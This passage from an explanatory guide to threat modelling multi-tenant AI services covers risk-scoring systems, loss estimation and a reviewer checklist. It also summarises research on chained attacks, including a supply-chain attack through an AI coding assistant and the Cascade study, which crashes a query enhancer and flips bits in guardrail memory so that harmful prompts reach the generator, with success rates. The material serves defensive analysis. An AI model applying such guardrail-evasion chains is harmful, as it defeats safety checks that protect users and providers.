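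The method compares types of asset, but the example multi-tenant service runs two models. Under the method, someone who can contribute to the model developer's training data and send prompts to the base model has both capabilities, even though each applies to a different model. The analyst should therefore name the model in each entry.

Matching is most useful where every capability looks ordinary. The Intel researchers describe an attack on an AI coding assistant. The attacker needs to influence the code the assistant writes, change the project's list of software packages, trigger a build and know the name of one of the company's internal packages. The build tool then installs a malicious public package with the same name. The assistant needs most of these permissions to do its job, so a scanner that looks for individual flaws might report nothing.

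### What Cascade achieved

Banerjee and colleagues built a tool that searches for chains and tests them. The analyst describes the system and the attacker's goal and access. A language model then proposes combinations from a library of attacks on models, software flaws and hardware faults, and revises them until one works or time runs out. The library includes 100 research papers on attacks against models and 100 published software flaws.

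In the main demonstration, which crashes the query enhancer before attacking the guardrail and the generator, the researchers tried three ways of corrupting the guardrail's copy of the prompt, using 50 harmful prompts:

| What changes in the guardrail's memory | Guardrail fooled | Generator gives a harmful answer | Combined success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit of the word that gives the prompt away | 82% | 82% | 65–67% |
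| The attention setting for that word, so that the guardrail ignores it | 72% | 82% | 57–59% |
| The attention setting for a random word, so that it drowns out the rest | 94% | 82% | 75–77% |

The random change worked best and also required the least knowledge, since the attacker didn't have to find the incriminating word.

The combined figures are products of the success rates for each step, not counts of complete attacks. For the first row, the lower figure is 0.973 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.654, where 0.973 is the chance of a successful bit flip. Multiplying assumes that prompts that fool the guardrail are as likely as any others to work on the generator. The result would be about 80% if the same prompts failed at both steps, and about 62% if different prompts failed at each. The small sample adds uncertainty, because 41 successes in 50 are consistent with a true rate from about 69% to 90%.

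The bigger problem is that the multiplication treats the crash and the shared position on the victim's hardware as certain. If each had a 50% chance, the best combined figure would fall from 77% to 19%. In a separate test, the guardrail blocked only 63% of the harmful prompts that the generator failed to refuse, so more than a third of those prompts would have got through both models without any attack on memory.

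The paper is better evidence that such chains are worth looking for than of how often they would succeed. It also shows how easily an attacker could replace a step, because Banerjee and colleagues list several other flaws that could crash the first model and software bugs that could corrupt memory without Rowhammer. Patching one flaw might therefore achieve little. If the pipeline refused requests whenever the first model was down, a crash would not help the attacker get a harmful answer, whichever flaw caused it. The attacker could still cause an outage by crashing the model, so the provider would have to decide which harm is worse.

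### Scores out of ten

People often mistake the CVSS base score for a measure of risk to a particular service. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes only base scores and leaves users to adjust them for current threats and for their own systems. The LiteLLM flaw rated 2.1 needed this adjustment, because its low score was based on the assumption that strangers couldn't act as administrators.

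Scoring systems often rank the same flaws differently. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared CVSS with three alternatives on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months, and found very little agreement. One alternative was the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Fewer than 20% of the flaws that attackers exploited had ever had an EPSS score above 50% beforehand.

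This is a weaker criticism than it sounds. A flaw with a steady 10% chance of being exploited in any 30 days has a 72% chance of being exploited within a year, yet its 30-day probability would never pass 50%. The systems also measure different things, so some disagreement is inevitable.

*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) compares four scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015. The systems disagreed there too, enough that the choice of score could change which flaws an operator fixes first. Some of the researchers work for Lockheed Martin, which owns one of the four systems. The paper also cites a survey of 196 CVSS users in which the same people rated flaws differently at different times.

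OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has adapted CVSS to AI agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to March. The assessor rates ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, tools and memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and then calculates:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

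AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Suppose a flaw has a CVSS score of 5.0 and a public demonstration, and the agent's ratings add up to 6. The uplift is 5 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 2.9, so without defences the flaw scores 7.9, which is high.

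With strong defences, even the worst possible flaw scores 6.7, and OWASP's "high" band starts at 7.0. A single judgement that the defences are "strong" can therefore keep any flaw out of the top two bands. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience. It also warns users not to average scores or read meaning into decimals within a band.

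The larger problem for the example service is that the ten ratings describe an agent and don't measure how many tenants are affected. A key to three tenants' logs could therefore get the same score as a key to 100 tenants' logs.

### Estimates in money

Like FAIR, two methods from late 2025 estimate losses from their frequency and size. Huwyler says the workflow has six steps but lists only five: examining how exposed the system is, identifying threats, turning them into specific scenarios, estimating frequency and impact, and setting aside a financial reserve.

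Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, designed their method to estimate how much AI adds to risks such as cyberattacks:

1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage.
3. Estimate these values for attackers without AI.
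4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much an AI model could help.
5. Ask experts how the values would change at different levels of benchmark performance.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

The experts give a lowest, a highest and a best estimate for each value, and their confidence in the range. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they showed one expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one person in one field.

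Applying the method to a single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who know both AI and the subject. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it probably underestimates rare, extreme losses, because its ranges express uncertainty about the average and not the full spread of outcomes. A small provider could still use just the second step and the ranges.

| Method | Input | Output | Typical error |
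|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Properties of one flaw | A score from 0 to 10 | Treating the base score as the risk to a particular service |
| OWASP's AIVSS | A CVSS score and ratings of the agent, the threat and the defences | A score from 0 to 10 | Letting an untested claim of strong defences decide the rank |
| Attack graph | Flaws, permissions and connections | Paths to an asset, sometimes with probabilities | Multiplying probabilities of steps that aren't independent |
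| FAIR-style annual loss | Frequency and size of loss | Money per year | Hiding a guessed frequency, or a rare disaster, in an average |
| Huwyler's workflow | Scenarios with ranges for frequency and impact | A range of losses and a reserve | Using counts of reported incidents as frequencies |
| Murray and colleagues' six steps | Scenarios, expert estimates and benchmark results | The chance that losses exceed a given amount | Missing extreme losses and links between the estimates |

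### How little anyone knows about frequency

The methods that express risk in money all need incident frequencies, and hardly any exist. Murray and colleagues consider reports of AI incidents too scarce for robust quantitative analysis. Huwyler classified 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025 and found that 61% involved misuse, 27% unreliable outputs and 5% the supply chain. These are shares of reported incidents, and nobody knows how many services ran without one, so the figures can't give an incident rate for any service. Such a database would probably also miss a tenant who read another tenant's prompts without being noticed.

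An EPSS score is the probability that a flaw will be exploited somewhere in the world. EPSS covers only published software flaws, so it does not score a monitoring key with too much access.

A provider's own history is of limited help in estimating how often a threat will occur. Five years without a recorded theft of the monitoring key can't rule out an average rate of 0.6 thefts a year, even if the provider would have noticed every theft, because at that rate there is still a 5% chance of no thefts in five years.

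### Ranking two threats to the example service

Suppose someone steals the monitoring key 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. Each theft costs $810,000 on average, the value worked out from the logs it opens. Suppose also that twice a year a flood holds the service at its limit of 100 GPUs for three days, at $6,480 a day. All the frequencies are invented:

monitoring key: 0.2 × $810,000 = $162,000 a year

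flood: 2 × $19,440 = $38,880 a year

The key comes first by a factor of about four. Since the frequencies are guesses, the useful question is how wrong they would have to be to reverse the order. Each row below changes one input and keeps the others fixed:

| Input | Value used | The flood comes first if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts of the key per year | 0.2 | Below 0.048, or about once in 21 years |
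| Chance that a theft causes each tenant's loss | 0.3 | Below 0.072 |
| Floods per year | 2 | 9 or more |
| Length of each flood | 3 days | More than 12.5 days |
| Harm from each flood besides the GPU bill | $0 | More than $61,560 |

The order looks fairly safe against a mistake in any one of these, but two smaller mistakes together would change it. The flood would come first if thefts were a little under half as frequent as assumed and floods a little over twice as frequent. The last row also shows that the comparison is uneven, because the key's value includes the tenants' losses and the flood's cost doesn't. A reseller that lost a large customer during three slow days might lose more than $61,560.

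Either of two decisions by the provider would reverse the order without any change in the frequencies. Encrypting the logs with a second key would lower the loss from each theft of the monitoring key to $81,000, or $16,200 a year. If the provider instead counted only its contractual liability, the loss would be $45,000 per theft, or $9,000 a year. The provider should therefore state whose losses the ranking includes.

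Giving the key's annual loss as exactly $162,000 would overstate how much anyone knows. At 0.05 to 0.5 thefts a year, the loss is between $40,500 and $405,000. At one to six floods a year, the flood costs between $19,440 and $116,640. The key probably costs more, but the ranges overlap. This comparison shows the provider which estimate to improve.

### When the largest loss should decide

Suppose better storage of the key reduces thefts to 0.04 a year. The annual loss from theft falls to $32,400, so the flood now ranks first. But if the tenants' losses occur together, there is still about a 1.2% chance each year of losing $2.7 million at once. If the provider had to compensate its tenants in full and had $1 million in cash and insurance, one such loss would put it out of business. It would take 52 floods to cost $1 million, so a provider that wants to survive should still deal with the key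 first.

Ranking threats by annual loss can also hide the value of a fix. Giving 100 similar tenants separate log keys reduces the largest loss from a single theft from $50 million to $0.5 million, but doesn't change the average annual loss. Each threat therefore needs an estimate of its largest plausible single loss as well as its annual loss.

The order of the work may differ from the order of the threats, because some fixes are much quicker to make. A quota of 12 GPUs for each tenant would reduce the cost of a flood through one tenant's account from $6,480 to $720 a day and save $34,560 a year. The second key for the logs would save $145,800. If the quota takes an afternoon to set up and the second key takes three months, the provider should set the quota before starting on the key, even though the quota saves less.

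### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can't prove that a threat model is complete, but can ask for evidence that its authors did the work:

| What to check | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| The map matches the service as it runs now | A revision later than the last event that should have prompted one, and a drawing of each recurring state |
| Every shared component has an owner and a test | A person's name and a dated result for the gateway, cache, logs, network and GPUs |
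| Someone tried to break isolation between two tenants that the tester owned | The accounts, route, software versions and number of attempts, plus a control showing that the test could have detected a failure |
| Every attacker has a position, access, knowledge, a budget and a goal | A separate comparison of capabilities and attacks for each one |
| Every unseen part has a written assumption | The assumed capability, the reason for assuming no more, and what would change it |
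| Every excluded attack has a reason | The requirement that the attacker can't meet |
| The ranking shows its uncertainty | A range and a source for each frequency, the point where the order reverses, and the largest single loss |
| Every accepted risk has a name and an expiry date | The signature of someone with the authority to pay for the loss |
| Every fix works | A repeat of the test that found the weakness |

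The control for the isolation test is easy to forget. For the cache, it is the repeat request from the same account.

The record of an accepted risk might read: "The head of operations accepts the shared monitoring key until 31 March 2027, or until a fourth tenant joins, whichever comes first." After that, somebody has to decide again whether to accept the risk. Without a date, a temporary exception can stay in place after everyone who remembers the reason for it has left.

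The hospital firm won't get most of this evidence from its provider, but it can run the cache test itself and ask for the names and dates. If the provider refuses a request, the firm can record what it couldn't verify as an assumption in its own threat model.

Two analysts working separately can give a rough idea of how many threats are missing. Suppose one finds 20 threats, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first one's threats, so perhaps found half of all threats. That would make 30 in total, and the two lists together contain 25 of them. The true total is probably higher, because analysts with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

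### Signs of a poor threat model

The quickest way to test a threat model is to read it with the service's name covered. If it could describe any cloud product, it is probably a copied catalogue of attacks that nobody checked against the service. A diagram with a single box labelled "AI platform" suggests a similar problem, because it leaves out the sharing between tenants that happens inside that box.

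Some faults show up in the rankings. If nearly everything scores "high", the provider can't tell which threats to address first. Scores as precise as 7.43 with no source suggest that someone entered numbers without analysing the threats. A reviewer can ask what would move the top threat to second place, and an author who did the analysis should be able to answer within a minute or two.

Omissions can also show that a threat model is incomplete. A list of attackers without any employees, suppliers or paying customers leaves out most of the people with access. A list of defences that names products but gives no test results shows what the provider bought, but not whether it works. If the model lists no excluded attacks, the team either considered very few or didn't write down its reasons for ruling any out.

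A reviewer can also take a real incident that the threat model's authors didn't have in mind and check whether any entry covers it. Two good examples are the dashboard that hid other tenants' records while its key could read them all, and the Hugging Face dataset converter that had access to far more than one dataset. A threat model with no entry for what a component's credentials can reach would cover neither incident.
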